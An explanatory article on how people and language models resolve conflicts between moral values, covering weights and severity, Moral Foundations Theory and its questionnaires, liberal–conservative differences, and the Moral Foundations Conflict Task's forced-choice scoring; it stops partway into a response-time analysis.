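# How people and language models prioritise conflicting moral values

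## What does it mean to put one moral value before another?

Most people hold several moral values. They think it wrong to hurt others, cheat, betray a friend or defy a legitimate authority. These values often don't conflict in ordinary life, but when they do, a person has to set one aside. Moral psychologists study which values people set aside and how consistently, while moral philosophers ask which value a person ought to set aside. More recently, researchers have asked the same questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Writers in all these fields use "priority", "ranking" and "weight", often loosely, although the words have different meanings.

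An employee learns that a friend on her team has billed for hours he did not work. She can report him or keep quiet. In real life she would have other options, such as talking to him first. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, object that experiments with only two choices exclude such options. Suppose for now that she has talked to him and he has refused to correct the bill.

Fairness is a reason to report the false hours, because somebody paid for work they did not get and the rest of the team worked the hours they billed. Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) wrote *Moral foundations vignettes*, a collection of short descriptions of wrongdoing for use in experiments. They class an employee's lie about her working hours as a breach of fairness, along with cheating in an exam and taking a short cut in a marathon. They kept close-knit groups out of their fairness cases so that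 loyalty would not be a factor, whereas the case discussed here involves a friendship.

Loyalty seems to favour staying silent about a colleague who padded his timesheet, whereas an employee would have no such reason to spare a stranger. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes a clash between norms of fairness, which require equal treatment of all persons and groups, and norms of loyalty, which require a person to favour her own. But the employee also belongs to a team and a company, and may owe them loyalty too. Reporting her colleague then sets one loyalty against another, a point that van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) make against accounts that treat whistleblowing purely as fairness against loyalty.

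It is harder to tell whether avoiding harm favours reporting or silence. The friend may lose his job if the employee reports him. Silence may hurt a client who goes on paying too much, or a colleague who takes the blame when the project runs over budget, and the employee may not know how likely any of this is. Authority favours reporting if the company requires staff to disclose false billing, but it becomes ambiguous if her own manager tells her to drop the matter. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes a similar test case, in which a manager presses an employee to say nothing about the misconduct of a well-connected senior colleague.

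So she can give a moral reason for either choice. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014), in *Corruption in the Context of Moral Trade-offs*, likewise observe that corruption in general may be a trade-off between two moral concerns, even when it looks like a choice of wrong over right. The employee faces a **value conflict**, a situation in which no available option fully respects every moral value at stake. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include easy cases. In an example from Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee sees a child collapse in the street. Stopping to help breaks a promise, so there is a conflict, although nobody should need long to resolve it. Philosophers usually use the term "moral dilemma" only for harder cases.

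### Why a ranking does not settle the case

A **ranking** is an order of values from the most to the least important. Suppose the employee ranks fairness above loyalty. This ranking alone doesn't determine whether she will report her friend, because it doesn't include how badly each option would violate each value.

The **weight** of a value is how much it counts per unit of violation when a person trades values against each other. **Severity** is how bad a particular violation is, as distinct from the weight of the value it violates. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) illustrate the difference in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*. When asked how much it matters that someone "showed a lack of respect for authority", one person may picture a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier refusing an order. Their answers may differ even if authority has the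 same weight for both, because they imagined violations of different severity.

We can put numbers on the employee's case, leaving harm and authority aside. In this example, fairness has a weight of 3 and loyalty a weight of 2, so fairness ranks higher. The friend has padded his hours only slightly, so the breach of fairness has a severity of 2. He told her about it in confidence, and they have been close for twenty years, so the breach of loyalty would have a severity of 4. The wrongness of each option is the weight of the value it breaches multiplied by the severity of the breach.

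| Option | Value it violates | Weight | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | Fairness | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Report the friend | Loyalty | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Reporting costs more than silence, so she keeps quiet. Loyalty wins, although fairness has the greater weight.

This is consistent. Had the friend billed falsely for months, the severity of the unfairness might be 5, the weighted unfairness of silence would be 15, and the employee would report him without any change in her weights. Her decision changes at a severity of about 2.7, where 3 times the severity equals 8. More generally, she chooses fairness whenever the breach of fairness is more than two-thirds as severe as the breach of loyalty. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. For the employee, avoiding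 one unit of unfairness makes up for one and a half units of disloyalty.

A value near the bottom of the ranking can also decide the matter. In the original example, authority could be added as the value she cares about least, with a weight of 1. If silence also breaks a company rule, with a severity of 3, the total against silence rises from 6 to 9. This exceeds the total of 8 against reporting, so she now reports her friend, even though her ranking has not changed.

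Under **strict priority**, by contrast, the higher value always wins, however small the breach of it and however large the breach of the lower one. If fairness has strict priority over loyalty, the employee reports her friend in the original case, and she would still report him if he had rounded up a single quarter of an hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes the full scheme, in which moral precepts have a fixed order and each gives way only to those above it. The entry also gives the standard objection, which goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Preventing harm often matters more than keeping a promise, but when the harm is slight and the promise very important, it is hard to believe that preventing the harm must still come first.

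Strict priority and a very large weight can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an experiment uses only violations with severities between 1 and 10. If fairness has more than ten times the weight of loyalty, the mildest unfairness outweighs the worst disloyalty on that scale, and every verdict is the same as it would be under strict priority. The difference would appear only in a more extreme case, such as one where the disloyalty was a hundred times as severe as the unfairness.

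Strict priority gives no answer when the same value lies on both sides. If the employee's loyalty to her friend conflicts with her loyalty to the team, knowing where loyalty ranks doesn't help her. She has to compare the two breaches. Weighing lets her do this. Loyalty has the same weight on both sides, so weighing favours the option with the less severe breach.

The arithmetic also assumes that weights are fixed, so the employee applies the same 3 and 2 in every situation. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call this kind of model "especially simple" and contrast it with Ross's view that how much a duty counts depends on the situation. If Ross is right, the figures may describe this case well enough, but we can't assume they apply to the next one.

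A value's weight also depends on the units used to measure severity. If someone measures disloyalty in units twice as large, the severity of betraying the friend falls from 4 to 2, and the weight of loyalty must rise from 2 to 4 to keep all the verdicts the same. The product is still 8 and the employee behaves as before, but loyalty now has a greater weight than fairness. So the claim that one value has more weight than another has a definite meaning only if the severity of a betrayal and the severity of a fraud can be measured on a common scale. Some philosophers doubt that values such as loyalty and justice share any scale.

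### Endorsement, choice and conduct

To learn the employee's priorities, a researcher could measure at least three things: how strongly she endorses each value, which value she chooses when two conflict, and what she does. Waytz and colleagues measured all three in their work on whistleblowing, which they define as reporting another person's unethical behaviour to a third party.

For endorsement, participants rated on a six-point scale how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how far they agreed with statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society". A separate statement concerned loyalty to family members who have done something wrong. A person can give top marks to both values in this format. The employee might well do so, and a researcher would then learn that she cares about fairness and loyalty but not which she would sacrifice.

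To measure how people choose between values, a researcher has to put those values in conflict. Waytz and colleagues asked who is the more morally good person, someone fair and impartial or someone loyal and devoted. This is a forced choice, a test in which respondents must pick one of two options. Because they cannot answer "equal" or "it depends", the test gets a preference from people who would rather not state one, but it can also make a near-tie look like a firm conviction. Participants also aren't told what the fair person or the loyal person has done, so they have to imagine how serious those actions were.

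In another, more concrete measure of theirs, participants read about seven offences, ranging from stealing a dollar from a restaurant's tip jar, through embezzling $1,000 from a workplace, to a fatal stabbing. For each offence, they indicated how likely they would be to report the culprit if it were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close family member. This design varies both sides of the conflict, because a worse offence makes silence harder to justify and a closer relationship makes reporting more of a betrayal.

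Variation of this kind matters because a researcher can learn very little about weights from a single choice. If the employee says she would keep quiet, the arithmetic above implies only that the total for loyalty exceeded the total for fairness. She may give loyalty the greater weight, or she may give fairness the greater weight but consider a few padded hours a petty matter. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask her about one false hour, then a week of them, then a year, and look for the point at which her answer changes. Turning that point into a ratio of weights still requires an independent measure of severity. With more than two values, her choices between pairs must also be transitive, meaning that they fit together into a single order.

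Conduct is what the employee actually does. Her answer about what she would do, however sincere, is still a choice about an imagined case, and Demaree-Cotton and Kahane caution that judging a hypothetical situation is rather different from facing a dilemma. She may say that she would report her friend and then find that she cannot do it when she faces him. Waytz and colleagues went beyond imagined cases by also studying whistleblowing in an online marketplace. Conduct brings a researcher closer to what matters in practice, but it also reflects motives other than the moral values in conflict. The employee may stay silent because she fears losing her job, so her silence would be poor evidence that she puts loyalty before fairness.

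### What people put first and what they should put first

Endorsement, choice and conduct all belong to the descriptive question of which value people put first. The normative question is which value they ought to put first. Suppose the employee discovers that nine out of ten of her colleagues would keep quiet. She has learned something about her office, and perhaps about how they will treat her if she speaks up, but whether she ought to report her friend remains an open question. Likewise, a sound argument that she ought to report him does not show that she will.

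The two questions are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. "Fairness has a weight of 3" can mean that this figure fits the employee's decisions, or that fairness really counts for that much and she would be wrong to treat it otherwise. Surveys add to the confusion because they involve both kinds of claim. When a researcher asks whether the employee should report her friend, each respondent gives a normative judgement, but a finding that 60 per cent answered "yes" would be a descriptive fact about the respondents.

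Demaree-Cotton and Kahane define a genuine moral dilemma by the moral reasons that actually apply, not by how the person feels. Someone who must choose between innocent lives faces a dilemma even if they are too callous to be troubled by it. Being racked with guilt over a missed coffee doesn't create one. They accept that it may be enough for psychologists to study what most people experience as a dilemma. That is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the psychologists' results as settling what morality requires.

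The same distinctions apply to language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask models for advice on problems like the employee's, and companies use them for work in which similar conflicts arise, so a model's tendency to favour one value over another can affect many decisions without anyone intending it. Researchers have therefore borrowed tests from psychology. For example, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the vignettes that Clifford and colleagues wrote for human respondents. A model may rate fairness as highly important and still advise the employee to protect her friend when it reads about the padded timesheet. The model's actions may also differ from its advice.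 To observe them, a researcher would have to give the model access to the billing records and an email account and see whether it reports the friend itself.

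## What does Moral Foundations Theory claim, and how does it measure moral concerns?

Researchers who study moral priorities in people and language models take many of their tests from Moral Foundations Theory. Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed the theory in the 2000s to explain why similar moral concerns appear in many societies, even though people disagree strongly about what is right.

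Until then, most moral psychologists had treated morality as the protection of individuals. Lawrence Kohlberg studied how children come to understand justice, and Carol Gilligan argued that care for vulnerable people was a separate basis for moral judgement. Elliot Turiel defined the moral domain as judgements about "justice, rights, and welfare", so for him a rule about food or mourning that protects nobody counted only as a convention.

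The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that many people see such rules differently. For example, he and his colleagues recorded the view among Brahmins in India that a son does wrong if he eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Shweder analysed how people in India and the United States talked about morality, and distinguished three "ethics". The ethic of autonomy protects individuals and their rights, the ethic of community protects families, institutions and people's roles in them, and the ethic of divinity protects the soul from degradation. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) reports that educated, secular Westerners in later studies relied mainly on the ethic of autonomy, while other groups made more use of the ethics of community and divinity.

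To find the psychology behind these ethics, Haidt and Joseph compared lists of virtues from many cultures with evolutionary research on humans and other primates. They counted a moral concern as a foundation if it was widespread and if somebody had already published a plausible account of how its psychology evolved. Their 2004 paper concentrated on four foundations and suggested in a footnote that loyalty might be separate from authority, and later papers list five foundations.

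### The foundations

Haidt and his colleagues claim that the foundations are innate, meaning "organized in advance of experience" but still open to change. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, call this a "first draft" of the moral mind, which experience then edits. Haidt and Joseph's evidence for innateness is indirect, consisting of matches between common virtues and evolutionary explanations. But the claim is fairly modest, because Haidt and Graham need only suppose that children learn some lessons more easily than others, for example that they learn to be loyal to their family more easily than to betray it.

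Haidt and Graham also claim that the foundations work through intuition, meaning that people feel approval or disapproval quickly, before they reason about a case. They compare each foundation to a taste bud that makes certain things pleasant or unpleasant. Culture then determines which virtues people build on these reactions and how much they value them, so two societies can share all the foundations and still have very different moralities.

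The table gives the five original foundations. The examples are vignettes by Clifford and colleagues. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* quotes them from the 21 vignettes that its participants judged.

| Foundation | Concern | Proposed evolutionary origin | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and cruelty | Mothers' sensitivity to distress in their young | A woman remarks aloud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans |
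| Fairness | Cheating, reciprocity and justice | Cooperation between unrelated individuals who return favours | A boy jumps a queue because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Betrayal of one's group | Life in small groups that were wary of outsiders | An American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate superiors, and their duties in return | Life in hierarchies whose leaders gave protection | An employee tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in front of others |
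| Purity | Degradation of the body or soul | Disgust, which protects against disease | A morgue worker eats a pizza off a corpse |

Care and fairness correspond to Shweder's ethic of autonomy, loyalty and authority to the ethic of community, and purity to the ethic of divinity. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) also sorts the foundations into two sets. It calls care and fairness **individualising** because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity **binding** because they hold groups together. Both sets restrain selfishness, the first by giving individuals rights that others must respect and the second by tying people into roles and institutions that limit what they do. Purity counts as binding on this account because shared rules about food and sex mark a group's boundaries and restrain its members'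 appetites.

Haidt proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, in his book *The Righteous Mind*. It concerns domination and coercion, as when a man forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. Wikipedia's article *Moral foundations theory* traces the change to complaints from economic conservatives, for whom fairness meant that people get what they have earned, even if the result is unequal. The founders have never insisted on a fixed number of foundations, and the main instruments differ in how many they measure. Anyone comparing two reported rankings therefore has to check which foundations the researchers measured.

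### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The standard version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much each of a list of considerations matters to them when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Examples are whether someone suffered emotionally, whether someone acted unfairly and whether someone did something disgusting. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* describes the scale, which runs from 0 (the consideration has nothing to do with the respondent's moral judgements) to 5 ("one of the most important factors"). Graham and colleagues describe these ratings as "self-theories", meaning people's beliefs about their own moral judgement. These beliefs may not match how people actually judge.

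In the judgement part, respondents rate how much they agree with statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One purity statement is "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", and one loyalty statement is that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. The developers intended this part to capture judgements about more specific situations, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* questions whether it does. The objection seems fair for these two statements, since neither describes anything a person did.

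Each part has three scored questions per foundation, so a respondent's six answers for a foundation add up to a score between 0 and 30. Two further questions are included to detect respondents who are not paying attention. The scoring sheet by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, gives the averages for politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

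The questionnaire became the usual measure of the foundations, but *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which answers to questions about the same foundation correlated poorly with each other, especially outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. Iranians and Americans, for instance, answered in such different patterns that researchers could not directly compare their scores.

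Fairness was a particular problem because it combined **equality** and **proportionality**. Suppose two colleagues share a bonus, and one did most of the work. Someone who cares about equality may want them to get the same amount, while someone who cares about proportionality will want the harder worker to get more. *All Things Being Equal* (Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues, 2019) had already found, in a national sample of about 3,000 Americans, that proportionality and what it calls equity were each distinct from the original five foundations.

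Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with separate scales for equality and proportionality in the second version of the questionnaire. They tested 116 statements on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and discarded those that worked badly or repeated others. After surveying 3,902 people in 19 other countries, they kept 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and none for liberty. They dropped the relevance ratings, and respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5.

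The new equality and proportionality scales seem to measure different things. Their average correlation across the 19 countries was only 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. The equality scale is narrower than its name suggests, because all six statements are about money, resources or rewards. One is that the world would be better if everyone earned the same. A person who believes strongly in equal rights but accepts unequal pay could therefore get a low score. The proportionality scale includes pleasure at seeing cheats punished, so the padded timesheet would be a matter of proportionality.

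The new data also complicate the division into individualising and binding foundations. In an American sample, care and equality formed one cluster, and proportionality joined loyalty, authority and purity in the other. In the 19-country survey, Atari and colleagues found two clusters in only three countries, Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, and in Peru equality clustered with purity. They conclude that how the foundations cluster depends on culture.

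### Vignettes

People may endorse a principle and still judge a breach of it leniently. Clifford and colleagues wrote their vignettes to measure judgements of concrete acts. Each vignette begins with "You see", is 14 to 17 words long and describes one person's behaviour. The researchers also included odd but harmless acts, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, so that respondents would not expect every act to be wrong.

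To check that each vignette violated only one foundation, they had about 30 people rate how wrong the act was and choose the main reason why. They kept a vignette if at least 60 per cent picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20 per cent picked any single other one. They then asked 510 people to rate how wrong the acts were in all 132 remaining vignettes, and used the patterns in the answers to recommend a set of 90.

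The care vignettes split into two groups, because people who judged emotional cruelty harshly did not always judge physical harm harshly, particularly harm to animals. Ratings of the liberty vignettes were less closely related to one another. Vignettes about coercion by husbands, boyfriends or parents formed a group, but most of those about bosses and teachers did not belong to it.

Making the vignettes so clean also narrowed the foundations. The loyalty cases usually involve someone who publicly embarrasses a group in front of a rival group, unlike an employee who reports a friend's false hours. The fairness cases are about cheating and free riding and leave out racial, sexual and structural inequality, so "fairness" in the vignettes is closer to proportionality than to equality.

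The vignettes also differ in severity. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average wrongness rating was 2.0 for the loyalty vignettes and 2.8 for the purity vignettes. This difference doesn't show that the respondents gave purity more weight, because eating off a corpse (a purity vignette) is a far more extreme act than an ambassador's tactless joke (a loyalty vignette).

### Liberals and conservatives

The theory is best known for its application to American politics. On his website, Haidt recalls using it to explain to Democrats why most Americans had preferred George W. Bush to John Kerry in 2004. He and Graham proposed that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations. Graham and colleagues tested this idea in four studies.

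Study 1 had 1,613 adult participants, recruited through Project Implicit, a research website. Of these, 902 called themselves liberal, 366 moderate and 264 conservative. Participants rated the relevance of 15 considerations, three for each foundation. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to care and fairness, and conservatives gave higher ratings to loyalty, authority and purity. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and income, and were similar in the United States, Britain and a mixed group of other countries.

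Haidt and Graham had already published results from this survey for people at the two ends of the political scale. The most conservative participants rated all five foundations about equally, while the most liberal rated care and fairness far above the rest. Most people are far from these extremes, and Graham and colleagues stress that the differences were not absolute. People across the spectrum considered care and fairness highly relevant, and liberals on average did not dismiss the binding foundations.

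The 2,212 people in Study 2, all in the United States, rated relevance and also how much they agreed with 20 statements, four per foundation. One authority statement was about a soldier who obeys orders he disagrees with because it is his duty. The political pattern was the same, and for the binding foundations it was considerably stronger in the statements than in the relevance ratings. It also appeared when the researchers measured political identity indirectly, by how quickly people associated liberals or conservatives with themselves. But some of the measures were poor. The four loyalty statements had an internal consistency of only 0.24, against a conventional minimum of 0.70, so answers to one only weakly predicted answers to the others.

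In Study 3, the researchers asked how much money people would need to violate each foundation. On YourMorals.org, 8,193 volunteers took part, and the main analysis covered the 6,619 who placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. For each of five acts per foundation, participants could say they would do it for free, choose one of six sums from $10 to $1 million, or answer "never for any amount of money". They had to assume that nobody would find out, that nothing bad would happen to them and that they could not use the money to make amends.

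The acts included:

- **Care:** kicking a dog hard in the head, or sticking a pin into a child's palm
- **Fairness:** throwing out a box of ballots to help a favoured candidate
- **Loyalty:** burning one's country's flag in private, or renouncing one's citizenship
- **Authority:** cursing one's parents to their face, or slapping one's father, with his permission, in a comedy sketch
- **Purity:** receiving safe blood from a convicted child molester

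People across the political spectrum were most reluctant to violate fairness, with average answers close to a million dollars. As the researchers had predicted, conservatives wanted much more money than liberals to violate the three binding foundations. Liberals wanted slightly more money than conservatives to violate care. But once the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and religious attendance, conservatives were slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness, contrary to the prediction. Graham and colleagues suggest that conservatives are less willing to trade away moral rules of any kind, which would raise all their scores. That may be right, but they thought of it after seeing the results and did not test it. On every foundation, libertarians, whom they analysed separately, refused outright less often than liberals or conservatives.

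The amounts cannot be used to rank the foundations, because these acts also differ in severity. The researchers wanted to compare liberals with conservatives on the same acts, which avoids this problem.

Study 4 used sermons instead of survey answers. The researchers collected 69 sermons from Unitarian Universalist churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. They counted the words connected with each foundation, using a dictionary of 295 words and word stems. Unitarians used more care and fairness words, and Baptists used more authority and purity words. Contrary to the prediction, Unitarians also used more loyalty words (0.52 per cent of all words, against 0.22 per cent for Baptists).

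But a word count cannot distinguish praise from criticism. One Unitarian preacher mentioned authority only to warn the congregation against basing their beliefs on it. So the researchers took the 23 words that contributed most to the differences and had people rate all 3,281 uses in context, without knowing which church each came from. In these ratings, the Baptists expressed more support for loyalty, authority and purity, and the Unitarians more support for care and fairness. The loyalty result now matched the prediction, because Unitarians had often used words such as "individual" to argue for independence from the group.

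The agreement between four different methods is good evidence that the political difference is real, at least among people like those studied, but weaker evidence of how large it is. The first three studies used volunteers, far more of them liberal than conservative, and the sermons came from denominations that the researchers chose because they were far apart. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the items they picked, and that conservatives may care more than liberals about some kinds of fairness. Later researchers have retested the pattern with other samples and measures.

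### Why high scores do not reveal priorities

Respondents rate one item at a time in both versions of the questionnaire and in the vignettes. As in the whistleblowing research, they can therefore give the highest rating to values that conflict.

This is true even of statements that seem to put one value first. According to a care statement in Study 2, government must "first and foremost protect all people from harm". According to a fairness statement, "the number one principle" when government makes laws should be that everyone is treated fairly. These principles conflict whenever a government could prevent harm by treating some people unfairly, but a respondent could agree strongly with both and receive the maximum score for each.

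A group can score high on nearly every scale. In the survey by Atari and colleagues, Egyptians averaged more than 4 out of 5 on every scale except equality, where they averaged 3.56. Japanese respondents scored lower on all six scales, averaging between 2.27 and 3.14. Egyptians may hold all these values more strongly, or they may just be readier to choose high ratings. Either way, their averages of 4.42 for loyalty and 4.38 for care are almost no help in predicting whether they would betray a friend to spare a stranger from harm.

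A large gap between scores doesn't necessarily show which value people would prioritise in a conflict. Politically moderate Americans score about eight points higher on fairness than on purity, but part of that gap reflects the choice of questions. If the developers replaced the statement about chastity with one condemning sex between siblings, purity scores would probably rise without anyone's values having changed.

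Haidt and Graham give a similar warning about their own slogan that justice is half of morality for liberals and a fifth of it for conservatives. The fractions only reflect the number of foundations. Haidt and Graham see no reason to think that each foundation accounts for a fifth of conservatives' judgements, and they accept that fairness may even be the most important concept in those judgements. They also hold that other foundations can suppress compassion and override fairness, but they give no rule for when this happens.

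The study of money came closest to measuring a trade-off, but it set each foundation against personal gain. If someone would neither kick a dog nor burn a flag for a million dollars, we learn that she won't violate either value for that sum. A researcher would have to make her choose between the two acts to find out which value she would give up for the other.

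## Which value wins when people must choose between two?

In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) made people choose directly between the five original foundations. Their computer test, the Moral Foundations Conflict Task, shows two phrases side by side, each expressing a different foundation. Participants pick one as fast as they can, going by their gut response.

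### The Moral Foundations Conflict Task

In half of the test, participants pick the better of two virtues. Some virtues are actions, such as "treat everyone equally" (fairness) and "put family before yourself" (loyalty), and others are traits, such as "respectful" (authority) and "pious" (purity). In the other half, participants pick the worse of two vices, such as "cruel" (care) or "promiscuous" (purity). Calling a vice worse counts as a choice for the foundation it violates. The researchers adapted the test's 75 words and phrases from the dictionary that Graham and colleagues used to analyse sermons.

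Five foundations form ten pairs, and each pair comes up 16 times, which makes 160 choices. Every foundation belongs to four of the pairs, so it appears in 64 choices. Its score is the share of those 64 choices in which the participant chose it.

Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues gave the task to 75 students in Britain in 2015, and to 700 British adults in 2018.

| Foundation | Average share, 75 students | Average share, 700 adults |
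|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Loyalty | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Purity | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Care won clearly in both groups. The adults chose it about 48 times out of 64. The lowest ranks are less certain, because loyalty, authority and purity differ by no more than 0.03 among the adults, and the order of authority and purity is reversed between the two groups.

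If everyone had always followed the same ranking, the shares would have been 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0. The actual shares are much closer together. People may rank the foundations differently, or the same person may choose differently depending on the phrases, and averages cannot separate these explanations.

### Choices and questionnaire scores

The participants also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so each had one ranking from ratings and another from choices. The researchers compared the two using Kendall's tau. Suppose a woman's ratings put the foundations in the order care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity, while her choices put them in the order fairness, care, loyalty, purity, authority. Of the ten pairs of foundations, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided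 by the total number of pairs, so here it is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and opposite rankings have a tau of −1. A tau of 0 means that as many pairs are reversed as are in the same order.

Tau averaged 0.47 among the 700 adults, which means that roughly seven pairs in ten were in the same order. Individual adults ranged from −1 to 1. The average for the students was 0.50. The researchers call this a "50% match", which understates the agreement, because a tau of 0.50 means that between seven and eight pairs in ten were in the same order.

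Some of this agreement arises because most people put care near the top and purity near the bottom on both measures, so one participant's choices would partly match even another participant's ratings. A better test is whether people who rate a foundation higher than others do also choose it more often. Among the adults they did, with correlations from 0.32 for loyalty to 0.59 for authority. Among the students, the correlations for fairness (0.20) and authority (0.30) were not statistically significant. Measurement error lowers all these correlations, so ratings and choices may be more closely related than they appear.

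### Intuition or quick opinion

Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues argue that their task reflects moral intuition more closely than the questionnaire does, because participants have little time to adjust their answers to fit their political identity. If the choices depended on deliberation, distracting participants should make their choices more erratic and weaken the match with their questionnaire answers. The researchers tested this in two experiments with students.

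In the first, 49 of 99 students heard a high or low tone every two seconds while they made their choices, and had to count the high ones. Tau was 0.65 with this memory load and 0.60 without it. In the second, 46 of 89 students drank alcohol beforehand, in a dose meant to produce a blood alcohol content of 0.03, the level at which attention and judgement begin to suffer. Tau was 0.64 for the drinkers and 0.56 for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

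So the match persisted, but the tests were mild. About 35 per cent of the tone-counters miscounted by five or more in at least one block of around 20 high tones, so they may not have listened closely. The researchers did not measure the drinkers' blood alcohol, and they recruited drinkers and non-drinkers separately instead of assigning them at random. Ahluwalia's doctoral thesis on the test, *Moral foundations conflict task*, reports a further experiment in which extra deliberation did not seem to change the match either, although that experiment also had limitations. If people choose much the same way when hurried, distracted, slightly drunk or thinking harder, their choices may be intuitive, or they may just have settled opinions that they can report quickly.

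### The constant-sum problem

Each of the 160 choices adds one win to one foundation. Since every foundation appears 64 times, a participant's five shares must add up to 160 / 64, or 2.5. This removes a weakness of the questionnaire, on which some people rate everything highly. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, list this as an advantage of forced choice, but they also explain the problems that arise when everybody's scores have the same total.

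Some negative correlations are built into the scoring. If five scores always add up to 2.5, their sum has no variance. The variance of the sum is the five variances plus twenty covariances (each of the ten pairs counts twice), so the covariances must cancel the variances. If the five variances are equal, the average covariance is minus a quarter of one variance, and the average correlation is −0.25. For *k* scores with equal variances, the average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1).

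The average correlation between the adults' shares was indeed about −0.25, whereas the same people's questionnaire scores had an average correlation of about +0.29. Care and purity, for example, correlated at −0.43 in the task and +0.16 in the questionnaire. People who care more about suffering therefore don't necessarily care less about purity. They may have chosen purity less often in the task only because choosing care more often left fewer choices for it.

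The same constraint affects the results on politics. The table shows how each score correlated with conservatism among the 700 adults.

| Foundation | Task choices | Questionnaire ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Fairness | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Loyalty | +0.22 | +0.36 |
| Authority | +0.39 | +0.50 |
| Purity | +0.26 | +0.36 |

Both measures show the familiar pattern of conservatives giving relatively more importance to the binding foundations. But as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares point out, when scores have a fixed total, their covariances with any outside measure must add up to zero. If conservatives choose care and fairness less often, they must choose other foundations more often. Multiplying each task correlation by the standard deviation of that foundation's shares gives about −0.03, −0.07, +0.02, +0.05 and +0.03, which add up to zero.

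The arithmetic does not determine which foundations gain and which lose, so the pattern is still evidence about relative priorities, though not five separate pieces of evidence. The shares also cannot show whether conservatives differ from liberals by valuing authority more or by valuing fairness less. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give the example of scientists who get a low score for aesthetic interests only because their score for theoretical interests is very high.

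Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues conclude that their task is more strongly linked to politics than the questionnaire is, but most of their own figures do not support this. Conservatism, authoritarianism and a preference for hierarchy between groups together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in fairness on the task, against 30 per cent on the questionnaire. For the other four foundations, they accounted for more of the variation on the questionnaire, with a wide gap for purity (48 per cent on the questionnaire against 17 on the task). The researchers also rely on an index of overall fit, the Akaike Information Criterion, which favoured the task. But that index is for comparing rival models of the same data, and here one model fitted choices and the other fitted ratings.

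Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring for these problems and defend the forced-choice format. They recommend a statistical model in which each option has some appeal to the respondent, who picks whichever appeals more. The model estimates the strength of each trait from the pattern of choices, without giving everyone the same total. The distortion also differs from test to test. *It's All Relative*, an analysis of 49 samples who had taken both forced-choice and rating versions of personality tests, found that correlations between forced-choice scores were lower than those between rating scores, but the size of the difference varied widely.

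### What the response times show

A person who cares far more about compassion than piety can choose between them almost at once, while someone who values them equally is likely to hesitate. Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues used this idea to analyse the response times of the 75 students, who took about two and a half seconds per choice. They applied a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence:

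1. The participant reads the two phrases.
2. She gathers evidence about which to choose. The evidence is noisy, so the balance wavers, but on average it moves towards one of them.
3. When the balance reaches a threshold on either side, she chooses that phrase.

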